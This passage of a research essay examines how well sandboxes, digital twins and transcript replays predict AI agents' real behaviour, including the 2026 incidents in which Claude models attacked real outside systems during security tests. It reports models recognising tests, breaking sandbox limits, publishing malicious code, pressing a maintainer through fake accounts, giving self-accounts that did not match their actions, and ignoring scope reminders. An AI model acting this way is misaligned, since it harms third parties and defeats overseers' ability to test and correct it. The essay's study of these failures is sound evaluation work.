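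Repeating an experiment in a second sandbox helps show which differences matter. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the webpage with a plain ranked list of product data, the agents still favoured certain places in the list, but Gemini 2.5 Flash now favoured third place most. Because the position effect persisted but its exact shape changed, the result gives some reason to expect a position effect in a real store but is a poor basis for predicting its size.

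### When the agent recognises the test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is an agent's judgement, right or wrong, that it is in a test or simulation. Differences in this judgement between a sandbox and the real setting are especially hard to adjust for because they are internal to the agent. If the judgement changes what the agent does, the rates of behaviour within each group are no longer the same in both settings.

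If the agent recognises half of the impossible tasks as tests and does no harm in those, it must do harm in 40% of the rest to produce the measured rate of 20%. In deployment there are no tests to recognise, so even if the rate on ordinary tasks stayed at 2%, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 40% = 17.2%, nearly twice the reweighted figure of 9.2%.

If an agent recognises a share s of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, a measured misbehaviour rate of m corresponds to a real rate of m / (1 − s). As s approaches 1, the measurement becomes nearly useless. With s at 96%, a measured rate of 2% would be compatible with a real rate of 50%.

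UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of a current model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding it, and neither has to change behaviour, so the figure is not evidence that the model's real rate of harm is 25 times what tests find. But hardly any of those runs show what the model does when it doesn't consider whether it is being tested.

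Other measurements of evaluation awareness count different things. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online essay, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. That measure misses suspicions the model doesn't write down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure that includes these private suspicions, which is about 29% of transcripts for Mythos Preview.

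Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. A model with tools for reading the network's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge looked for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection seems right, since a reader would need that estimate to correct the other results.

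*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The rates alone don't show whether Mythos 5.2 scored lower than Mythos 5 because it respects boundaries better, because it is better at spotting tests of whether it respects them, or both.

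Looking only at the transcripts with no sign of suspicion would bias the sample, because the agent's suspicion isn't random. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview's awareness rose in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. The unsuspicious transcripts would therefore come disproportionately from scenarios where there was less harm to do, which makes the scenario a confounder.

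A better approach is to intervene on the suspicion itself. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages from a model's reasoning where it had noted that it might be in a test. Covert behaviour then increased, so the recognition had been suppressing some of the bad behaviour that the test was meant to find. The method can remove only the suspicion that the model writes down, and if the model still suspected a test after the edit, the experiment would underestimate the effect.

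Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. In a business simulation run by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 considered not refunding a customer for a faulty item because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, uses the case in the talk *Vending-Bench* to ask whether such a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer. If the agent would have refunded a real customer, the sandbox result overstates the danger. An analyst who knows only that the agent recognised the test can't tell whether the result overstates or understates the danger.

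Agents can misjudge whether their environment is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated reconstructions of a real incident for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases where testers had told Claude it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. How an agent behaves when it believes nothing is real therefore has some bearing on safety outside the sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

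### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is a more convincing sandbox. UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a realistic deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it to place four models as research assistants inside an AI company. To check the tool's realism, they asked the models to distinguish its transcripts from records of real deployment, and none could do so reliably.

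This success did not carry over to UK AISI's later sabotage study, which used 297 scenarios and newer models. When asked, every model in that study could reliably tell the scenarios from deployment data. The newer models may have been better at recognising tests, or the subject of the scenarios may have made them recognisable. A convincing file system and chat history don't help much if the task itself, such as changing the behaviour of a future model, mostly turns up in safety tests. Both the models and the scenarios changed between the two studies, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

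A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unasked, or act on it if it does. But given this result, UK AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew about the test, so the absence of sabotage doesn't show that they would never sabotage real work.

Andon Labs runs real businesses with AI agents in charge and uses them as the starting point for simulations. It copies an agent's accumulated history at a chosen moment, clones the surroundings as far as it can, and simulates what follows. Petersson reports that agents in these copies showed much less sign of recognising a simulation, especially in the first few turns. During the talk he asked a cloned shop agent whether it was in a simulation, and it described itself as running a real store. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an agent's answer to a direct question doesn't establish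 what it would infer on its own. The history is also real only up to the moment of copying, and every later email from a simulated supplier gives the agent another chance to notice something odd.

### The same agent inside and outside

Another way to test how well a sandbox predicts reality is to run comparable tasks in both. Few studies come close to this, and most published pairs of results differ in too many ways to isolate the sandbox's effect. In 2025, the best model on the rebuilt sites of *REAL*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks. Operator scored 68.6% on live sites in the test by Akkil and colleagues. The gap probably reflects differences in agents, tasks and grading rules, rather than agents doing better on the live web than on tidy copies with the CAPTCHAs removed.

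Andon Labs offers a closer comparison, because it tests models in a simulated business and has also put some of them in charge of real ones. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating and setting prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest in the results Petersson presented, with a healthy profit. The same model was one of three Claude versions that took turns running a real shop in San Francisco. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, the shop's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. The larger drops were rent, which Petersson doesn't blame on the models. But the shop made only 512 sales, worth $17,194, and running the AI cost $15,744, or 92% of that revenue, not including stock or staff.

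The company's café in Stockholm also did badly. Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000. The agent over-ordered and was easy to fool. When a customer wrote in claiming to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to have a barista apply it.

In both cases the real business did worse than the simulation would suggest. We can't say how much worse, because a shop with rent and employees is harder to run than a vending machine, and a loss in one can't be subtracted from a profit in the other. The discount email suggests one likely reason for the gap. Real customers try things that the simulation's designers may not have thought of, so the sandbox may contain too few of the situations in which the agent fails. Reweighting could fix that if the simulation had included some such customers. Otherwise, the developer would have learned about the problem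 only from the café.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compares people with simulated stand-ins more directly, using language models to play customers using a shopping assistant. The simulated customers could do the tasks, but they chose exactly the same product as a human participant in only 1.3% of cases. Two humans might not agree very often either, and a comparison between human shoppers would show how much of the gap is ordinary variety in taste. The difference in what the two groups reported afterwards may matter more. The simulated customers' accounts of the assistant were more uniformly positive than the humans' accounts, and less varied and nuanced. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated customers would probably think it better than its real customers do.

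## When can a digital twin stand in for the real environment?

A digital twin is a simulation built to predict how one particular real system would respond to chosen actions. A twin of a shop has to predict what that shop's own customers would do if the agent raised the price of milk, whereas a sandbox only has to resemble some real shop, so its stock and customers can be invented. In the agent's loop, a twin is a guess at g and f, the two equations for the world that nobody has the code for. With a good enough guess, the analyst could once again reset the world and force events, as in a maze.

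Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, define what a good enough guess would be. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting situation and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes the real system would produce if somebody carried out those actions. In Pearl's notation, for actions a₁ to a_T:

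P_twin(outcomes | start, a₁, …, a_T) = P(outcomes | start, do(a₁, …, a_T))

A correct digital twin of a car must accurately predict the share of cars that skid, for both hard and gentle braking, but it doesn't have to predict whether a particular car will skid. Such a twin would also give the right results for an agent that chooses each action based on what has happened so far.

### Why logs cannot certify a twin

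The obvious check on a twin, comparing its output with records of the real system, can give the wrong result, as it does for a fleet of cars that Cornish and colleagues describe. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard, but nobody recorded the age of the pads.

Suppose that drivers braked hard in 70% of the logged emergencies, always with new pads, and that 10% of these cases ended badly. In the other 30%, the pads were old and the drivers braked gently, but 90% of these cases would have ended badly if they had braked hard. The true rate of bad outcomes for hard braking across the fleet is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. Because the logs include hard braking only with new pads, a twin that correctly predicts 34% would look less accurate than one that predicts 10%,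 which matches the logs exactly.

More logs would not help, because none of them shows how the 30% of cases with gentle braking would have ended under hard braking. The logs would be the same whether all of those cases would have ended well or all would have ended badly. Cornish and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever some logged cases depart from the sequence of actions in question, even with infinitely many logs. This is again the difference between seeing and doing, so observational data alone can't certify a twin.

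A digital twin can be certified if whoever chose the logged actions relied only on chance and information in the logs. A randomised trial guarantees this. Logs of an AI agent's own actions may come close, because the developer can record everything the agent saw. Human drivers and nurses notice things that nobody writes down, so the assumption is much harder to defend for records of their work.

### How logs can refute one

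Logs can still rule some predictions out. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published a way to do this that makes no assumption about hidden factors. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes twice, first as if they had all gone well and then as if they had all gone badly. For hard braking, this gives:

lowest possible rate = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0% = 7%

highest possible rate = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100% = 37%

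The true rate must lie between 7% and 37%, whatever the drivers knew. A twin that predicts 45% is therefore wrong, and no explanation involving brake pads can change that. A twin that predicts 20% is compatible with the logs, but so are twins that predict 10% and 34%, so compatibility alone doesn't show that a twin is right.

The range is 30 percentage points wide, which is the share of logs in which the driver did something else. The range soon becomes very wide for agents that take many actions in a row. If 70% of the remaining logs follow the sequence at each step, only about 17% of all logs follow it for five steps. The table assumes that 10% of the runs that followed the whole sequence ended badly.

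| Steps in the sequence | Logs that follow all of it | Possible rate of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7% to 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 5% to 56% |
| 3 | 34% | 3% to 69% |
| 5 | 17% | 2% to 85% |

With two steps, the logs can no longer refute a prediction of 45%.

Cornish and colleagues get narrower ranges by asking about narrower groups. For example, an analyst might consider only emergencies where the car is still going straight after one second. If nearly all those drivers carry on in the same way, more of the relevant logs follow the whole sequence. Logs that depart from the sequence still count if they fitted the group until then. Narrowing the resulting range further requires extra assumptions, such as a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence the choice of action.

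In practice, the test also has to allow for chance. The main version of the procedure adds one margin to the edge of the range and another to the twin's average, and rejects the twin only if the two still don't overlap. With 1,000 logs and 1,000 twin runs, each margin is about 4.3 points at the 5% significance level. The top of the range rises to 41.3% and the twin's 45% could be as low as 40.7%, so the test does not reject the twin. With 2,000 of each, the margins shrink to 3 points and the test rejects it.

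### A simulated body against hospital records

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared the simulator with intensive-care records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, in 25 combinations, over the first four hours of care. They used 5% of the records to choose what to test and the rest to run the tests.

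Each hypothesis concerned one quantity, such as blood sodium, in one group of patients under one sequence of treatments. The hypothesis was either that the twin's average was at least the lowest value compatible with the records, or that it was at most the highest. The test rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses after a correction for the number of tests. With a less cautious way of calculating the margins, it rejected 281. With Manski's original ranges, without the narrower groups, it rejected only 22 of 690.

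The rejections showed that Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. None of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate or the 172 about breathing rate was rejected. Starting values may explain much of this pattern. The researchers could set a simulated patient's heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate to match the real patient's, but blood chemistry and skin temperature started from defaults. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concerned quantities that started from defaults. A developer could begin repairs with those quantities, and a doctor would know which outputs to distrust. The lack of rejections for heart rate is weaker evidence, because the ranges may have been too wide to expose an error.

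The study also shows that comparing a twin directly with records can mislead. In two examples involving bicarbonate in the blood, the test refuted the twin in the case where its average was closer to the recorded average, but not in the case where it was further away.

All of this assumes that the real system still behaves as it did when the records were made. A twin that passed its tests on last year's patients might fail on this year's if the hospital has started admitting sicker people.

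### Driving simulators

Developers of driverless cars increasingly test their software in world models, neural networks trained on recordings to generate what would happen next given the car's actions. Waymo has simulated a recorded drive as if the car had taken another route, according to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026).

These models mostly learn from actions that human drivers chose. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that the models' predictions about other actions are extrapolations that nobody has validated. The logs could do little to check these predictions. If drivers swerved in 2% of the logged cases, Manski's range for swerving would be 98 percentage points wide, so the logs could rule out almost no prediction about swerving.

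A digital twin's extrapolations can make dangerous situations look safe. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that a model trained mainly on routine driving can systematically replace impending collisions with harmless outcomes, in video that still looks plausible. Realistic video is therefore weak evidence that a twin is accurate. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models and found that the one with better video was worse at following the actions it was given.

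They propose a ladder of evidence for such simulators. At the bottom, the video only has to look right. Higher up, different actions must lead to suitably different futures, and the developer must state the conditions in which the model is valid and prevent it from giving results outside them. The developer must then be able to tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving software. Simulated results count as evidence of safety only at the top, where somebody has measured how well they predict real ones.

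Many validation studies fall well short of that. *RealEngine* (2025) reports a gap of only about 1% between driving scores on real and simulated sensor data, but in a test where the surroundings did not react to the car. The result suggests that driving software treats the simulated images much like real ones, but does not show how another driver would respond to the car. *DriveE2E* (2025) offers digital twins for testing cars at intersections, but does not include a controlled check on real roads. Such a check is difficult because traffic at a real intersection is never the same twice, and controlling it could endanger other road users.

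*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares a world model with real vehicles. The developers ran six versions of their driving software in the world model and ranked them by two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking. The rankings matched those from real-vehicle tests, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. (The minus signs presumably mean that the two tests score in opposite directions.) This is the right kind of evidence, but six versions are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% intervals for their strength are about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98, respectively. The six were also versions of one company's software, and a rival's car that drives differently might expose errors in the world model that they did not.

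### Market replays and generated markets

A replay of recorded orders leaves out the agent's own effect on prices, so it can serve as a digital twin only while the agent trades little. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) reports this simplification in its own simulator, and calls it mild when the agent accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%.

Real markets give researchers a standard to test against. When an institution splits a large order into many small ones, the price typically moves according to a square-root law:

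price change = σ · Y · (Q / V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

Q is the size of the whole order, V the day's trading volume, σ the daily volatility of the price, and Y a constant of about 0.5. An order for 1% of the day's volume, in a share with a daily volatility of 2%, would move the price by about 0.1%. An order four times as large would move it about twice as far.

In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) used this law to test five market simulators, all neural networks trained to predict the next message in an exchange's data feed. They inserted large orders split into 100 parts and measured the response in five American shares. The control, a plain replay, resembled the real data more closely than any of the networks, but its prices did not respond to the orders at all.

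The networks responded, but too strongly. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, β was between 0.66 and 0.93, so an order four times as large moved the price 2.5 to 3.6 times as far. Y was four to seventeen times its value in real markets. In real markets, the price falls back to about two-thirds of its peak displacement soon after the buying stops, and later to about half. In four of the five networks, the price instead ended up beyond where it was when the order finished. In the fifth, the price fell back, but prices in that network also drifted so much without any order that the fall proves little.

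To check that the networks were reacting to the orders, the researchers repeated every run with the orders hidden from the network, so that only the exchange's matching rules could move the price. In all 25 combinations of network and share, the effect was at least three times as large when the network could see the orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the errors to the networks' short memory. Confounding may also contribute, because traders often buy when a price is already about to rise, and a network that learns from their records may treat an order as the cause of a rise that would have happened anyway.

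The benchmark compares simulators with a general law, using one order size relative to trading volume and one month's data, so it can expose a bad simulator more easily than it can confirm a good one. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) adds a feedback rule instead of relying on a network to learn the effect. Under this rule, past trades push the price and the push gradually fades, which reproduces both the flattening curve and the price's partial return.

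A replay can be wrong for reasons other than price impact. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a portfolio system in a paper account, which trades with pretend money at a broker. A replay of the same period finished 25.8 percentage points above the account, partly because some of the account's orders were never filled. Paper trades can't move market prices, so price impact explains none of the gap, and a real account might have fallen further behind.

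### Language models as customers

A company that wants a twin of its customer service needs simulated customers, and language models are the cheapest source. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models simulate customers. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which a language model usually plays that role. They then repeated the tasks with 31 different language models as the customer, keeping the same agent, GPT-5.2, and the same scoring rules.

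The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and a higher share with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8%. The transcripts suggest this is because simulated customers tended to supply all their details at once and to change approach quietly when the agent made a mistake, while people gave less information and complained more. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.

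This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with customer-service logs, because the researchers chose the tasks and the agent and changed only who played the customer. But the people were paid participants acting out instructions. A customer who has lost the money they paid for a flight may behave differently, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the one measured.

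The error also varies, so a company can't simply subtract it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company could overlook problems that affect those customers most. Simple repairs may not work. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it behave more like a person, some features improved, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

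### Can a wrong twin still be useful?

Defenders of simulation reply that few decisions need a correct twin. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent only needs to know which is better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on robots, gives less weight to whether a simulator's success rates are right than to whether it preserves the ranking of the robots' control software and the pattern of its failures. Some simulators preserve the ranking fairly well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a correlation of 0.78 between success rates in WorldGym, a learned world model, and success rates on real robots.

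A digital twin ranks agents correctly if its errors affect them all about equally, but not if one agent relies more than another on the actions the twin gets wrong. Suppose a cautious trading agent earns 3% in a real market and barely moves prices. A heavy trader would earn 5% if its orders didn't affect prices, but they push prices against it and lose it 4 percentage points, leaving 1%. A replay that ignores price impact ranks the heavy trader first. Training an agent in the twin makes this worse, because the agent learns to do whatever the twin wrongly rewards.

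Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulated customers to compare many agents, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the ranking changes. Some real trials can also correct the twin's numbers. Suppose an agent succeeds in 64% of 100 conversations with people and in 76% of simulated versions of the same conversations, so the simulation overestimates success by 12 points. If the agent then succeeds in 80% of 10,000 further simulated conversations, the corrected estimate is 68%. *Physical AI* describes this correction method for robots.

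The correction works even though the twin is wrong, as long as the paired conversations are a fair sample of the ones the company cares about. It helps more when real and simulated results are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and many simulated runs, the best version of the method removes up to 64% of the variance in the estimate, which is equivalent to running nearly three times as many real trials. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies the idea to cars by replaying two seconds of a real event, simulating the next eight, and comparing measures such as the distance to the nearest other road user, but serious crashes are too rare to supply many such pairs.

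An inaccurate twin can also help to find failures. If a simulated car hits a simulated cyclist, engineers can examine the case and test it on a track, and a false alarm wastes only their time. A twin that produces no failures is much harder to interpret, because a world model that turns collisions into near misses would give the same result. Engineers can check for this fault by starting the model in the last seconds before recorded crashes, giving it the drivers' actual actions, and counting how often it predicts the crash.

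## Can a real incident be replayed with one thing changed?

A replay starts from the record of a real run, whereas sandboxes and digital twins start from an environment that somebody has built. The analyst restarts the agent from a point in the middle of the run, usually after editing what it has seen, and checks whether it does the same thing again. The events before that point really happened, so the analyst only has to simulate what comes next.

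The method became important in the summer of 2026, after AI agents attacked real people and companies during security tests. Nobody could recreate the internet as it was during the attacks to find out why they happened, but the testers still had the transcripts and the developers still had the models.

### What happened in 2026

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic found seven runs, involving four Claude models, in which the agent attacked real outside systems through an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open.

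Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated system instead, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to give up eight times, but the exit command didn't work, and it ended up inside a third party's machine.

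UK AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, except that it had deliberately switched on internet access. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions were concentrated in a few runs. Mythos 5's occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer never did. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

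### How a replay works

Suppose an analyst wants to know why Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The transcript has more than 2,000 actions, and the model found the company's website at about action 1,816. The analyst cuts the transcript there and keeps the earlier part, which contains everything the model had seen, written and done up to then. A language model works only from this record when it chooses its next action.

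The analyst then edits one thing in this history, for example by adding a notice to a page the model has read, and lets the model continue many times with different random draws. To follow the model for more than one action, the analyst needs something to answer its commands, and usually has another language model invent the replies. A grader, typically a language model too, marks whether each continuation contains the behaviour in question. Then the analyst compares the rates:

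effect of the edit = P(agent acts | edited history) − P(agent acts | original history)

In a replay, the agent's memory and choice of actions are real, but invented replies stand in for the world. The two sets of runs share the same past and differ only in the edit and in chance, so there is no confounder at the moment of the edit. Anthropic trusts such comparisons more than any single rate because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so for both sets.

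The analyst also has to rerun the original history, because the recorded run is only one sample of what the model might have done. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it knew its target was real and let it take up to 10 more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these continuations. The recorded run, in which it did stop, was therefore unusual, and the transcript alone would wrongly suggest that the model usually stops once it knows its target is real.

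How lucky this was depends on whether the model kept having new chances to stop, which the replay didn't measure. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If something in the history had already determined that most runs would continue, those runs might never have stopped. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

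### A worked example

For Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared four versions of the history. The first was unmodified. The second added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, which made it more obviously real. In the third, the company's own system displayed a notice that access was not permitted. In the fourth, a message from the model's operator prohibited access.

Anthropic doesn't state the number of runs, but all its percentages are multiples of 1/48, so there were probably 48 for each version. The intervals in the table are based on that number.

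| Version of the history | Acted against the real company | 95% interval | Did more than read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69% | 55% to 80% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 53% to 78% | 17% |
| Notice that access is not permitted | 23% | 13% to 37% | 2% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% to 7% | 0% |

The last column counts runs in which the model changed data, tried to get past a login or scanned the system. In the rest, it only read pages or user data.

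To judge an edit, one needs the uncertainty of the difference rather than of each rate. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n runs each, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

This gives a drop of 46 percentage points for the notice, with an interval from 28 to 64, so the notice clearly mattered. The drop for the registration record is 2 points, with an interval from a drop of 21 to a rise of 17. The record may have had no effect, or a moderate one that 48 runs were too few to detect. The experiment does establish that authorisation affected this model's behaviour much more than realism did.

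These rates can also be used to estimate whether either message would have prevented the attack in the original run. By the bound that Dawid and Musio describe, the notice would have stopped the model in at least (0.69 − 0.23) / 0.69, or about two-thirds, of the runs in which it acted without the notice, and possibly in all of them. The rate with the operator's note was 0%, which puts the estimate for the note at 100%, so that single line would very probably have prevented the attack.

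All 48 runs start from the same moment of the same transcript, though. More runs would narrow the intervals, but Anthropic would need more transcripts to learn how Opus 4.7 would behave towards a different company or after a different afternoon's work.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, it attributed them mainly to operational mistakes. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet simulated.

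That is a causal claim, and the transcript alone can't support it. Perhaps Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation. Or perhaps it was set on finishing the task and wrote whatever made that look acceptable. It would write the same sentences and take the same actions in both cases. The log of the blue and red agents in the corridor had the same limitation, since it couldn't show which one was leading. Here too, the analyst needs to intervene, by changing the belief and observing whether the attack still happens.

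Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, and added evidence, such as genuine-looking security certificates, that the systems it was reaching were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-bounds action stayed at about 45%.

Suppose, as in the July explanation, that the model acted only when it saw no chance that the target was real. In the unedited runs, 89% didn't raise the possibility that it was real, so about half of those would have to have acted (0.45 / 0.89). With the added evidence, only 12% of runs didn't raise it, so the rate of action should have fallen to about 6%. It didn't fall noticeably. In an earlier part of the transcript, before the model had done anything harmful, the evidence also changed what the model wrote without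 clearly changing what it did.

Mythos 5's behaviour changed only when Anthropic added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. No run then published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated place to upload it. So there is some truth in the July explanation, because Mythos 5 did respond to being told that the target was real. But correcting a model's beliefs won't fix its willingness to carry on while any doubt remains.

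Other experiments suggested that Mythos 5's written statements about its surroundings didn't reliably reflect what it could tell about them. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The share of its answers admitting possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when an interviewer described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing despite a risk it had admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%.

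In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". UK AISI's researchers had been more careful, saying in early August that they weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### When the model's own account holds up

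A model's stated reasons can matter. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was dealing with a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise anyway. When asked directly, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to act. The replays fit this account, since evidence that the company was real gave the model no new information, while evidence about authorisation changed its behaviour. But when the interviewer went on to ask who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

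Anthropic intervened directly on the internal research model's written reasoning by writing the start of its next thought. The model stood down in every run where the inserted text described the environment as real, and in none where it described the environment as simulated. So in this case, the model's written reasoning did influence what it did next.

That experiment also included a control. When Anthropic inserted a neutral thought, which took no side, the model stood down in 14% of runs, compared with 5.5% when nothing was inserted. The gap may be chance, or inserting any words into a model's reasoning may disturb it slightly. Either way, the fair baseline for the "real" thought is 14%, much as a drug trial compares a pill with a placebo. Most of the other replays lacked a neutral edit, which matters little for an effect of 46 points but would matter for a small one.

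Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and that it considers replays more sensitive to how they are set up. This ranking seems hard to defend for questions about causes. A badly worded edit can make a replay misleading, but researchers can publish the edit and others can try a different one. More careful questioning won't help if the model cannot accurately report why it acted.

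### The reminder that seemed to wear off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going largely because it was already going. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the run restarted right after the reminder, it stopped in 90% of runs. That fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the restart, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

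The percentages are consistent with 20 runs each, which would give 95% confidence intervals of about 70% to 97% for the 90% figure and about 22% to 61% for the 40% figure. The drop is real, but the differences between one, two and three turns could easily be due to chance.

It would be natural to read this as showing that a reminder wears off within three turns, but the experiment measured something narrower. The turns after the inserted reminder came from the original run, in which there had been no reminder. The edited transcript therefore shows a model that read an instruction and ignored it three times. In Pearl's notation, the experiment estimates

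P(stop | do(reminder), do(next three actions = the recorded ones))

while somebody supervising a live agent would want P(stop | do(reminder)), with the agent free to react. Since 90% of runs stopped as soon as they read the reminder, a live one would have stopped most runs before there were three more turns to take. The 40% describes the minority that carried on, or an agent that inherits a history of disobedience. That is still worth knowing, because it suggests that an agent which has once overridden an instruction finds it easier to go on doing so.

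The same difficulty affects any replay that edits something well before the cut. The later part of the transcript records the agent's response to what it originally saw, so it may be inconsistent with the edit.

### Editing the summary instead

UK AISI's replays avoid much of this difficulty. A long run exceeds the amount of text that a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary just as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then edited the summary. A fact added there looks like something the agent learned earlier, and there are no later turns to contradict it.

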